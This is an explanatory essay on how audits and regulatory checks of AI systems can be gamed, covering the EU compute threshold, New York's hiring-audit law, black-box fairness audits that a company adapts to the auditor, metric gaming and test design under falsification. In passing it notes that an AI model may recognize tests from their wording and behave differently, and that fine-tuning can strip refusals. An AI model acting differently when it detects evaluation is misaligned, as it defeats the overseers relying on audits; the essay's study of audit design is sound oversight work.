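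The estimate of the pollution effect is less secure than that of the reporting effect. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the pollution effect, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The experiment tested the four changes together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Two years may be too short to show whether the new system lasts, since the engineers who do the rechecks could eventually collude with auditors.

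### The EU's compute threshold

Rules for AI models have thresholds too. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. It must also test the model for serious risks, work to reduce them and report serious incidents.

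The total covers more than the main training run. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say to count the computing that contributes to the model's abilities, including later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A developer can estimate it from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity they used. For the most common type of language model, the developer can also use the approximation

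operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Another trillion tokens would bring it to 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over.

The guidelines accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. The first model's true total could then be as high as 1.25 × 10²⁵, so two careful engineers could disagree about whether the same model exceeds the threshold. This measurement problem is probably minor, because the developer controls the process and can keep good records.

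The bigger gap is between computing and risk. The training total doesn't reflect training data quality or the efficiency of the training method, so as methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing. It also leaves out the computing a model does to answer a question. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's puzzle games varied widely with reasoning effort, although its training total stayed the same.

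Regulators still have a good reason to use training computation, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when nobody can test the model's abilities. The threshold also works more as a presumption than a final verdict. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its test results or number of users, and a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. A developer therefore gains less by stopping just short of 10²⁵ than Nvidia did by designing chips just under an export limit.

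A second threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines, such a company generally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A company could make a model considerably more dangerous with far less computation, for example by training it to stop refusing harmful requests.

A bunching test would be of little use for either threshold at present. Few companies train models on this scale, and many don't publish their totals, so no one could fit a reliable curve to the figures.

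### New York City's hiring audits

Companies have much more freedom under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check each tool every year for racial and gender bias, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

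The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. An employer that publishes a lower figure may attract a lawsuit, so 0.8 works as an unofficial pass mark.

The employer decides whether the law applies to its tool. The city's final rules cover only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, for example by producing a score that counts for more than any other factor. Two employers can therefore use identical software and reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote a study of the law, said it gives employers "almost unlimited discretion", according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

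In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. These counts don't establish widespread lawbreaking, because an employer with no audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

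In the published reports, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers may therefore have withheld the low ratios. Withholding could also cost them less, since the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation and a discrimination case can cost much more. Wright and colleagues stress that their data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

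*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected a larger set of reports, 116 audits published up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

The employer also hires the auditor, as the Gujarat factories did. The auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the outcome, but can still hope for repeat business. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that said tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on any point.

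The rules also leave a lot of choice over the data. An auditor can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there aren't enough real records, the auditor can use test data, as happened in 16% of the reports. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which produces about the same results for every group however biased the real tool is.

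For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 5%/15%, or 0.33. The published ratio of 1 would be accurate and follow the rule, but it wouldn't describe who gets an interview.

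Missing information can also change the result. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose the example with 100 men, 100 women and a ratio of 0.8 had another 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the ratio would be (40/120)/0.5, or 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible ratios for audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That case unrealistically assumes that every missing applicant belongs to one group. If the missing applicants resemble the known ones, the share falls to 28%.

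Some of these choices come from gaps in the rules. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, and let the auditor decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect. An honest auditor and a lenient one could both comply fully and reach different results.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* web page invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit, but applicants often have no way of knowing that a tool was involved. The department itself struggled to identify violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI, according to the state comptroller's announcement of a December 2025 audit, reposted by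 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for companies, reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one. In Gujarat, too, a second review of the same cases found many more problems than the first. But the comptroller was checking whether employers had followed the procedure, not whether their tools were biased.

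### Companies that write their own tests

The factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, but they didn't set the particle limit or decide how to measure particles. An AI company often chooses the test, the tester and the pass mark. METR, for instance, judged GPT-5.6 Sol against a threshold that OpenAI had written.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that governments and companies increasingly treat such tests as if they were technical standards. A standard for a medical device or an internet protocol is an agreed way of doing something. Experts develop it, usually under rules for consulting the people it affects, and a recognized body approves it. Testers then check products against it. With AI, companies and researchers often publish a test first, and people use the score as evidence of safety although nobody has agreed what a safe system must do.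 Because there are many tests and little agreement about which to use, a company can pick the ones that suit it.

They also argue that writing tests gives companies an authority they haven't earned. OpenAI's safety page, for example, presents the company's evaluations alongside claims to lead on child safety, bias and elections. People disagree about what is fair or harmful in all these areas, and machine learning experts have no special qualification to settle these disagreements. If a company's own test defines bias, the company has made a political decision before anyone sees a score.

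Immature tests can also be used to argue for delaying regulation. Abdu and Jacobs quote Senate testimony in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, contrasted the young science of testing AI with the much more mature testing of cars and airplanes, and called for more funding for measurement research. They read this as a case for delaying regulation while keeping the industry's experts at its center. Amodei was right that the tests were immature, and a rule built on bad tests can certify unsafe systems. But while regulators wait for better tests, companies judge themselves, and they have little reason to finish a test that their products might fail.

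The essay analyzes what companies and governments have said about evaluations. It doesn't compare results from company-designed and independent tests, so it has no equivalent of the rechecks in Gujarat and can't show how large any bias is. There are also practical reasons to involve companies, since they know their models best and control access to them. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that industries have captured ordinary standards too, by paying for research and filling committees, and they doubt that making AI evaluations more like standards would be enough.

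They want people to agree on standards before anyone designs the tests, with a formal role for the public and for experts in each kind of harm. Before any developer had a score to defend, doctors and patients would have to decide what counts as a dangerous reply from the invented medical assistant, and whether refusing to help someone with chest pain is one.

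## Auditing an AI system that can adapt its answers to the audit

Even if doctors and patients have agreed on what counts as a dangerous reply, and the regulator has chosen and paid the auditor, she still has to question the assistant, usually through an interface that the developer runs. She uses the answers to estimate a property of the system, such as the share of a medical assistant's replies that are dangerous, the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates in a hiring tool, or the share of a video feed's recommendations that are harmful to children. Researchers call this a black-box audit because she sees neither the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) nor what ordinary users get.

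A company that controls the interface can give an auditor compliant-looking answers while giving its users different ones. What the auditor can still prove depends on what else she can observe and how much she knows about the task beforehand.

### What a single interface can show

Suppose one hiring tool treats men and women alike and another doesn't, but the unfair tool's owner provides an interface that gives an auditor the same answers as the fair tool. If the auditor's only evidence is her questions and those answers, any rule she uses will give both tools the same verdict, so she can't fail the unfair tool without also failing the fair one. Asking more questions won't help as long as the answers still match.

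In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that a company able to adapt its answers to an audit can pass it however its deployed system behaves. The only exception is a set of questions for which no possible answers would pass, and such a set would fail every company. They conclude that an audit through one interface certifies only that interface, not the deployed system. The auditor's margin of error may be correct, but it measures how close her estimate is to the interface's rate, not the deployed system's.

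This result concerns what evidence can establish and doesn't show how often companies mislead auditors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues do cite researchers who found that TikTok's official data interface and its public one disagreed during the 2024 European elections. In an earlier project, Facebook gave social scientists faulty data, which the Washington Post reported in 2021 as a mistake. People found these discrepancies only because they had other data for comparison. An interface that accidentally serves last month's model would also mislead an auditor.

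### Do the answers pin down the model?

A more modest approach is to assume that the company answers honestly during the audit, and to ask how much those answers limit what it can do afterwards. In Yan and Zhang's framework, the company tells the auditor what type of model it uses and answers her questions with its real model. It may later replace that model with another of the same type, but the new one must give the same answers to her earlier questions, which she can check by asking them again.

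An audit is manipulation-proof if all the models that fit the recorded answers also agree closely on the audited property. In symbols, if μ is the property and ε is the largest disagreement the auditor will tolerate, she needs

max |μ(h) − μ(h′)| < ε

where h and h′ are any two models of the declared type that give the recorded answers. The left side is the spread that the answers leave open. The audit must also estimate the current model's μ to within ε.

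How hard this is depends on the type of model. Suppose a lender has 1,000 possible applicants and approves everyone whose income is above a single cut-off. The auditor can ask about the applicant in the middle of the income range, then about the middle of whichever half contains the cut-off, and so on. Ten questions chosen this way are enough to find the cut-off, which tells her the lender's decision on every applicant. Ten applicants picked at random would usually leave a wide range of possible cut-offs.

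Now suppose that the lender's model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of approvals. Of the 1,000 applicants, 300 belong to a minority and 700 to the majority, and μ is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. The auditor asks about 30 minority applicants and 70 majority applicants. A replacement model could keep the same answers for those 100 while approving the other 270 minority applicants and rejecting the other 630 majority applicants, or doing the reverse. The gap between the highest and lowest possible values of μ is therefore 270/300 + 630/700 = 1.8, compared with 2 if the auditor had asked about no one.

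Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove the general formula. If the auditor has asked about a share s₁ of one group and s₂ of the other, the spread is

2 − (s₁ + s₂)

The spread depends only on how many people from each group the auditor has asked about, so choosing them cleverly protects no better than drawing them at random in the same proportions. To reduce the spread to 0.1, she would have to ask about 95% of each group.

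Those 100 random answers still give a rough estimate of the lender's current approval gap, as an ordinary random sample would, but they are little help in estimating the gap after the lender changes its model.

Godinot and colleagues tested this with real types of model, using three data sets about school results, criminal defendants and incomes. They trained linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and collections of trees, with 500 combinations of settings, and assumed that an auditor had asked about a random 10% of cases. They also measured each model type's capacity, which is roughly how well it can fit answers assigned at random. The spread grew with capacity on all three data sets, and came close to 2 for the most flexible models on two of them. The spread was very small for the simplest models on the two larger data sets.

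The worst cases in this calculation are strange. No lender wants a model that approves everyone in one group whom the auditor didn't ask about. A company needs accurate decisions, which would rule out many of the models that fit the answers, but the auditor can't count on that unless she knows what accurate decisions look like. The experiments covered only yes-or-no decisions, and the largest data set had 22,268 records. Large language models have far more capacity than any model in the study, so a list of answers is unlikely to constrain them better.

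Yan and Zhang designed a method for choosing questions that can beat random sampling when the model type is simple. It requires the auditor to train many models of the same type as the company's, which is impractical for large models. They also proved that calculating in advance how much the method will help is computationally intractable.

### Comparing the interface with what users see

The auditor could tell the two hiring tools apart if she had a second source to compare with the audit interface. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a source that the company doesn't adjust for her, such as the public website. Even an honest company's two sources will sometimes seem to disagree. For example, the audit interface might ask for an applicant's sex while the public site takes only a résumé, so the auditor has to guess sex from first names. She therefore needs to know how many mismatches would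 suggest manipulation.

Let q be the share of cases in which an honest company's sources appear to disagree, and let p = 1 − q. If the interface gives altered answers in a share γ of cases, the mismatch rate becomes

γp + (1 − γ)q

because an altered answer shows up when the auditor has matched the sources correctly, and an unaltered one looks like a mismatch when she hasn't.

In the researchers' main experiment, q is 5.8% and the auditor compares 127 cases. With an honest company, she should expect about 7 mismatches and would see 13 or more only about 3% of the time, so 13 is a reasonable point to raise the alarm. If a tenth of the answers were altered, the formula predicts about 19 mismatches, and she would reach 13 more than nine times in ten. If only 2% were altered, she would expect about 10 and reach 13 about one time in six. The test is therefore weakest for a system that narrowly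 fails a threshold, where the temptation to improve the result is greatest because a small change is enough to pass.

The researchers had no access to a real audit interface, so they simulated both the interface and the auditor. They trained a model on American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. It gave a positive answer for women at only 24% of the rate for men, far below the four-fifths standard. The simulated interface gave answers that met the standard, and the simulated auditor guessed sex from names with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 comparisons out of 750 total queries, the simulated auditor detected the discrepancy 70% of the time.

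That is lower than the formula suggests, because the 32% altered share in this experiment should make detection almost certain. One likely reason is that the 32% refers to only one group's answers, not to all 127 cases. In tests of other kinds of alteration, detection ranged from 37% to 80%, so an auditor could easily miss some of them.

Detection was nearly certain in a second experiment, on criminal defendants, where the real model was much more biased. An interface that hides a large bias has to differ from the real system in many cases, so the difference is easy to find.

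Comparisons also take up queries that the auditor could have used to measure fairness. At one setting, the simulated auditor always detected the discrepancy and so would have known that the interface was wrong. But her margin of error on the ratio between women's and men's rates was about 57 percentage points, too wide to tell reliably whether the interface showed a ratio of 0.8 or 0.3.

The method assumes that the auditor gets her estimate of q from a source such as a census, not from the company, and that the company doesn't recognize her when she uses the public site. If she accepts too high a figure for q, she will treat any number of mismatches as normal. Hiding her identity makes her harder to recognize, but that may not be enough with an AI model that recognizes tests from their wording. A language model may also word its replies differently each time, so unless the auditor can tell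 a change of wording from a change of substance, q will be high and the test weak.

A mismatch may only mean that the audit interface is out of date, so it doesn't prove that the company is dishonest or that its system is unfair. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore judge separately whether the answers meet the fairness standard and whether the sources agree. If the sources disagree, a regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation before imposing a penalty.

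### Checking whether the answers are plausible

An auditor without a second source can still check whether the answers are believable. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes the auditor's prior knowledge as a set of plausible models, the models she could reasonably expect a company to use for the task. She checks whether the answers are fair and whether a plausible model could have given them.

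An auditor's knowledge of which models are plausible protects her only if the company does not have it. At least one plausible model must be fair, since otherwise she could fail the company without asking anything. A company that knows which models she considers plausible can therefore always answer as a fair one would, and pass the tests for both fairness and plausibility. This is a serious problem for audits that rely on published benchmarks or public data sets.

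In the practical version, the auditor privately collects cases whose correct answers she knows. She treats a model as plausible if its error on those cases is below a limit τ. Here, a set of answers is fair if both groups get positive answers at the same rate. The distance between the correct answers and the nearest fair set is δ.

The correct answers may differ between groups. If 80% of one group and 60% of another are employed, a system that predicts the same employment rate for both must make some mistakes. A large δ means that fair-looking answers contain many errors, so altered answers are easier to detect. If the correct answers are equal across groups, δ is zero and the test detects nothing, because altering an unfair model's answers to look fair needn't make them less accurate.

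To calculate the chance of detection, the paper assumes that the company's real model is equally likely to be anywhere in the plausible set, and that altered answers stay as close to the real ones as fairness allows. With n questions and r = δ/τ, the chance is

1 − [∫₀^arccos(r) sinⁿθ dθ + r(1 − r²)^((n−1)/2)] / W

where W is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2. The fraction being subtracted is the share of plausible models whose nearest fair answers are also plausible, and therefore escape detection. (The published theorem has a minus sign in front of the term r(1 − r²)^((n−1)/2), but the volumes in its proof require a plus.) If δ is 30% of τ, 100 questions would give a detection rate of more than 97%.

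Detection becomes certain when δ equals τ, but at that point no fair set of answers is within the error limit, so the auditor would also accuse an honest company that had deliberately equalized its results. The method's guarantee against false accusations assumes that every honest company's model is in the plausible set.

The experiments were less encouraging than the formula. The researchers used celebrity photographs and employment records from Minnesota, with two settings for each, and calculated the largest gap between groups that a company could hide without exceeding the error limit. As they increased the number of questions from 100 to 5,000, the hidden gap fell to zero in only one of the four settings, where the model judged whether the person in a photograph was smiling. Good models rarely get this wrong, so the auditor could set a tight limit. In the other three settings, a company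 could still hide some unfairness however many questions she asked.

The researchers got these results with a strict limit, setting τ at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained. An honest company with a slightly worse model could therefore have failed the plausibility test. A looser limit would have allowed a company to hide larger gaps.

The method is therefore most useful for tasks with clear answers. It would be harder to apply to the medical assistant, where doctors disagree about many replies, and harder still to a hiring tool if past managers' decisions are the only record of who was a good candidate.

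### When equivalent content gets different scores

A score can also mislead when everything the auditor sees is genuine. Suppose a video promoting extreme dieting appears in a feed with either of two captions. An automatic classifier scores it 0.95 for harm with one caption and 0.15 with the other, although the video is equally harmful with both. If the feed starts showing the second caption more often, perhaps just because more people click on it, the average score falls even though children see the video just as often.

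*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes a repair in which the auditor publishes a list of classes, each containing versions of the same content with the same meaning. The auditor gives every version the highest score in its class. The video now scores 0.95 with either caption, so changing the caption doesn't change the feed's score. Among repairs that give each class a single score and never lower any version's score, this one raises scores the least.

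The repaired score also puts a ceiling on harm. Let α, the coverage, be the lowest class score among the harmful classes. If 20% of the feed is harmful, those items alone contribute at least 0.2 × α to its average score. Working backwards from the score gives

harmful exposure ≤ score/α + η

where η is the largest share of the feed that could have the wrong label, harmful or harmless. The bound holds for any mix of the listed content, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the company's motives or strategy.

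Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with an invented catalogue. It has four harmless items, with scores from 0.05 to 0.14, and three harmful classes with two versions each. The scores within those classes are 0.95 and 0.15, 0.85 and 0.10, and 0.90 and 0.12. A simulated company chooses the most profitable mix whose average score stays within the auditor's budget, which is the highest score she accepts. The share of the resulting feed that is harmful is:

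| Budget | Original score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 | 1.000 | 0.012 |
| 0.20 | 1.000 | 0.074 |

With the original score, an entirely harmful feed passes at every budget shown. With the repaired score and a budget of 0.20, at most about 24% of the feed can be harmful (0.20/0.85, with no labeling errors). The simulated company's feed was only 7.4% harmful because harmless items also use some of the budget. The company combined a harmless item that scores 0.14 with a harmful one that scores 0.95, for an average score of 0.926 × 0.14 + 0.074 × 0.95 = 0.20.

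The scores of harmless items can also cause false alarms. A feed consisting only of the item that scores 0.14 would fail a budget of 0.10 even though nothing in it is harmful.

Giving each version its class's average score would also prevent a caption change from affecting the score, but the guarantee would be weaker. In the same catalogue, with a budget of 0.20, the simulated company's feed was 14.6% harmful under averaging, about twice as much as when each version received its class's highest score.

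The bound is only as reliable as its two constants, the coverage and the error term η. If the classifier misses every version of some harmful content and the highest score in that class is 0.05, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 is 0.20/0.05 = 4, or 400% of the feed, which sets no limit. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such a class separately as uncertified. η must also cover the worst case. If people who check the labels agree on average 82% of the time, the auditor can't set η at 18% on that basis, because the feed might consist mostly of the items they disagree about. If 0.18 can be justified as a worst-case η and coverage is 0.90, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 is about 40%.

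People also have to agree on the classes. If a class mixes harmful and harmless items, some of its labels are wrong and η grows. If the auditor instead splits classes whenever in doubt, a harmful version with a low score may end up in a class of its own. In a small test with six versions, a stricter standard for equivalence split one harmful class and lowered coverage from 0.85 to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, this drop in coverage raises the ceiling from 24% to a meaningless 200%.

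All the reported results use invented scores. The researchers generated 500 random catalogues, in which the company's feed was entirely harmful with the original score and 11.6% harmful on average with the repaired one. They designed every catalogue to have high coverage and to contain harmful versions with low scores, so the figures illustrate the repair but don't estimate how much harm real platforms hide. In another test, they took the classes from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, but invented the scores. The harmful share was 47.2% with the original score and 17.2% with the repaired one.

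The guarantee also assumes that the list of versions and the rules for grouping them into classes are fixed before the company responds. It doesn't cover new versions that aren't on the list, lobbying over the classes, or sampling error. Burnat and Davidson use "true harm" to mean the share of recommendations that show harmful content, but two feeds with the same share could do very different amounts of damage, depending on who watches them.

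### What deeper access would add

Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access. An auditor could get the model's weights, the logs of what users asked and received, or cryptographic proofs about the deployed model, and would learn something different from each.

An auditor who has the model's weights can run it on her own machine, where the company can't see her questions or change the answers. She can ask as many questions as her computing budget allows and study how the model works internally, including whether it recognizes tests. But she still has to establish that users get the same model. A deployed assistant usually includes other parts, such as hidden instructions, filters and search tools, and the company may update any of them the next day. She can use her copy to check for differences by sending identical questions to it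 and to the public service and comparing the replies, which is a form of two-source audit. The weights also don't show what people actually ask, so she could measure the assistant's rate of dangerous replies very precisely on questions that don't represent real use.

Logs are better evidence about use. They record real questions and the replies that users received from the whole system, and an auditor can sample from them at random. But the company keeps the logs, so to check for missing conversations, she could ask volunteers for copies of their own and look for these in the log. If 200 out of 200 are there, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of conversations like theirs are missing, although volunteers may not be typical users. Even a complete log doesn't record what users do after a conversation. It would show that the assistant gave someone dangerous advice about chest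 pain, but not whether that person followed it. Logs of medical questions are also extremely private, which limits who can read them.

Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to reveal either. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party proves a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A company could publish a commitment, a short code that ties it to specific model weights without disclosing them, and later prove that the committed model meets a fairness standard on an agreed data set. It could also prove that a particular answer came from that model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention several such proposals in their paper on prior knowledge, but describe them as more intrusive and technically restrictive than black-box audits and not yet adopted.

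A proof about the committed model doesn't show that users are talking to that model. To show that, the answers users receive would also need proofs, and someone would have to check them. A proof also depends on the definition and data that people chose beforehand. If the agreed formula counts refusals as safe, a company could prove that its assistant's rate of dangerous replies is 2.4% even if the assistant refuses to help a person with chest pain.

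## Designing checks that are harder to pass without the substance

An overseer who can't stop a developer from adapting to a check can still influence how the developer adapts by choosing how much of the test to publish, how much weight to give the result and how strict to make the standard. Economists have worked out the effects of these choices when the party being tested knows the rules and wants to pass.

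### Whether to announce the test

Suppose a regulator can test the invented medical assistant on only 10 of 100 topics. She fines the developer $1,000 for each tested topic on which the assistant is unsafe, and making a topic safe costs the developer $60. If she announces the ten topics in advance, the developer fixes those and leaves the other 90 alone. If she picks them at random and keeps them secret, each unsafe topic has a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, or $100 on average. That is more than the $60 repair, so the developer fixes all 100.

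If a repair costs $300 instead, announcing ten topics still gets ten repairs, but the secret test gets none, because the developer would rather risk an average fine of $100.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses police and speeding drivers as a metaphor for testing in schools. It argues that how much to tell students about a test depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are. Students who find learning difficult should know exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard works better for abler students.

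The regulator can also take a middle course by naming 33 topics and secretly testing ten of them. An unsafe topic on the list then carries an average fine of about $303, slightly more than the $300 repair, so the developer fixes all 33. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) finds that concentrating effort can also make sense in policing. The best strategy for minimizing crime can include random crackdowns, which are intermittent periods of unusually heavy surveillance.

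Lazear's argument is about getting people to make an effort, but a regulator also wants to know how safe the assistant is. A perfect score on ten announced topics is accurate for those ten, but she can't infer anything from it about the other 90, so her verdict should cover only the topics she announced. Testing a secret random sample of topics lets her estimate safety across all 100, even when repairs cost too much for the test to prompt any.

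### Relying less on a score that people can manipulate

The more a developer's rating depends on a score, the more the developer gains by manipulating that score. Frankel and Kartik (2019) conclude in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that a decision maker should commit to giving such a score less weight than the data seem to justify.

In their model, each party's observed score is

x = η + mβγ

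Here η is the score a developer would get without manipulation, γ is the developer's ability to game the score, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is the weight the overseer gives the score. The overseer wants a rating as close as possible to η, and sets it at βx plus a constant, where x is the score. If all developers gamed the score equally well, the constant could cancel out the exaggeration. But gaming ability varies and the overseer can't see it, so a high score may come from a safe developer or from one that is good at gaming the score.

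In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, an overseer who studies data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate it will give the score a weight of 1. Developers respond, the score becomes less informative, and she lowers the weight. She may keep adjusting until she reaches 0.7, where the weight matches what the data support, but the best weight is lower, at about 0.6.

These numbers fit a simple case in which η has a variance of 1, gaming ability is unrelated to it, and manipulation adds a variance of 0.875 when the weight is 1. The rating's average squared error is then

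(1 − β)² + 0.875β⁴

The first term is the cost of giving too little credit for real differences, and the second is the cost of manipulation.

| Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1.00 |
| 1 (assume no manipulation) | 0.875 |
| 0.7 (match the manipulated data) | 0.30 |
| 0.6 (commit to using it less) | 0.27 |

Most of the improvement comes from accounting for manipulation at all. Lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the error by only about 9%, and the lower weight is hard to sustain. Developers manipulate less at the lower weight, so the data then support a weight of 0.76, and the overseer will be tempted to raise it. If developers expect her to do so, they will manipulate more.

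Frankel and Kartik treat all of this effort as gaming. If a higher weight also leads some developers to make their assistants safer, reducing it would lose some of that improvement, an effect their model leaves out. A governance check has no β to adjust, but an overseer can apply the same idea by basing her verdict less on the developer's own figures and more on a sample she has drawn herself.

### A stricter standard than the real one

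In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study pass-or-fail tests and ask which test is best when the tested party can pay to look better than it is. Their leading example is a car maker with a defeat device.

Suppose passing a test is worth $10 million to a developer, and hiding each percentage point of dangerous replies from the test costs $10 million. If the ceiling is 2.5%, a developer whose assistant gives dangerous replies 3% of the time will spend $5 million to show 2.5%. If the regulator lowers the test's ceiling to 1.5%, that developer would have to spend $15 million, which is more than passing is worth, so it gives up. A developer at 2%, which deserves to pass because the real ceiling is still 2.5%, spends $5 million to show 1.5%. Every assistant below 2.5% can pass, and no developer with an assistant above 2.5% finds cheating worthwhile. Perez-Richet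 and Skreta call cheating by deserving parties "productive falsification" and prove that the best test depends on it.

If hiding a percentage point costs only $3 million, a developer whose assistant is at 3% can show 0% for $9 million, and the regulator can't set a ceiling below 0% to stop it. Passing is worth $10 million, so the developer would gain $1 million by cheating. To remove that incentive, the regulator has to let the assistant pass 10% of the time when its developer doesn't cheat, since that chance is also worth $1 million. If cheating gets even cheaper, the test must also sometimes reject a reading of 0%.

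A regulator would struggle to defend passing an assistant she knows is too dangerous. The stricter ceiling is also unfair to honest developers, because one at 2% that falsifies nothing will usually fail. The model doesn't account for this unfairness because its test designer cares only about which assistants pass. Its more practical lesson is that detecting how much a developer has falsified helps most when falsifying has little downside for the developer. If it has none, no test can provide useful information without such detection.

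Testing more intensively can backfire during a trial period. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer or regulator who keeps someone on probation, where a bad candidate can pay to imitate a good one. Suppose imitation costs a bad developer $1 million a month and failing would cost it $20 million. If the test has more than a 5% chance a month of catching the developer when it doesn't imitate, imitation becomes worthwhile, and the test stops distinguishing good developers from bad ones. The overseer can therefore test gently and wait, or decide at once and risk a mistake. The problem matters most when approval is hard to reverse. If monitoring never ends, a bad developer has to keep behaving well, which may be all the overseer wants.

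### Automatic air monitors in China

China provides unusually good evidence on what continuous measurement can do. Local environmental bureaus used to collect air readings and submit them to the central government, which didn't validate them. Local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting targets, and a bureau could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number. From around 2012, cities connected their monitors to a network that sends readings to the central government in real time.

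*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations just before and after automation. Reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic meter. The average after automation was 99.5, so the old reports had left out about a third of the pollution. The PM10 instruments and method stayed the same. Satellite readings showed no jump, so the air probably hadn't changed.

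Greenstone and colleagues also tested 74 cities separately and found significant underreporting in 33 of them, many more than chance would produce. Underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation, which suggests residents had been protecting themselves too little. But the government was also telling people more about air pollution at the time, so the new readings may not explain all the increase.

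In *Replication*, Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024) reproduced the main results, which held up with different weather data and statistical choices. They found a slight jump in satellite readings in one subsample, but it was too small to matter.

The new system also made it harder to leave out bad days. Previously, a station needed readings from only 60 days to report an annual average, so a bureau could have ignored the other 305. The new minimum was 324 days. If nearby monitors disagreed, the network sent an alert automatically.

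Local bureaus still operated the stations, and some officials began to interfere with the equipment. In Xi'an, they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that city governments then started giving other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%, and the increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements did not change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement.

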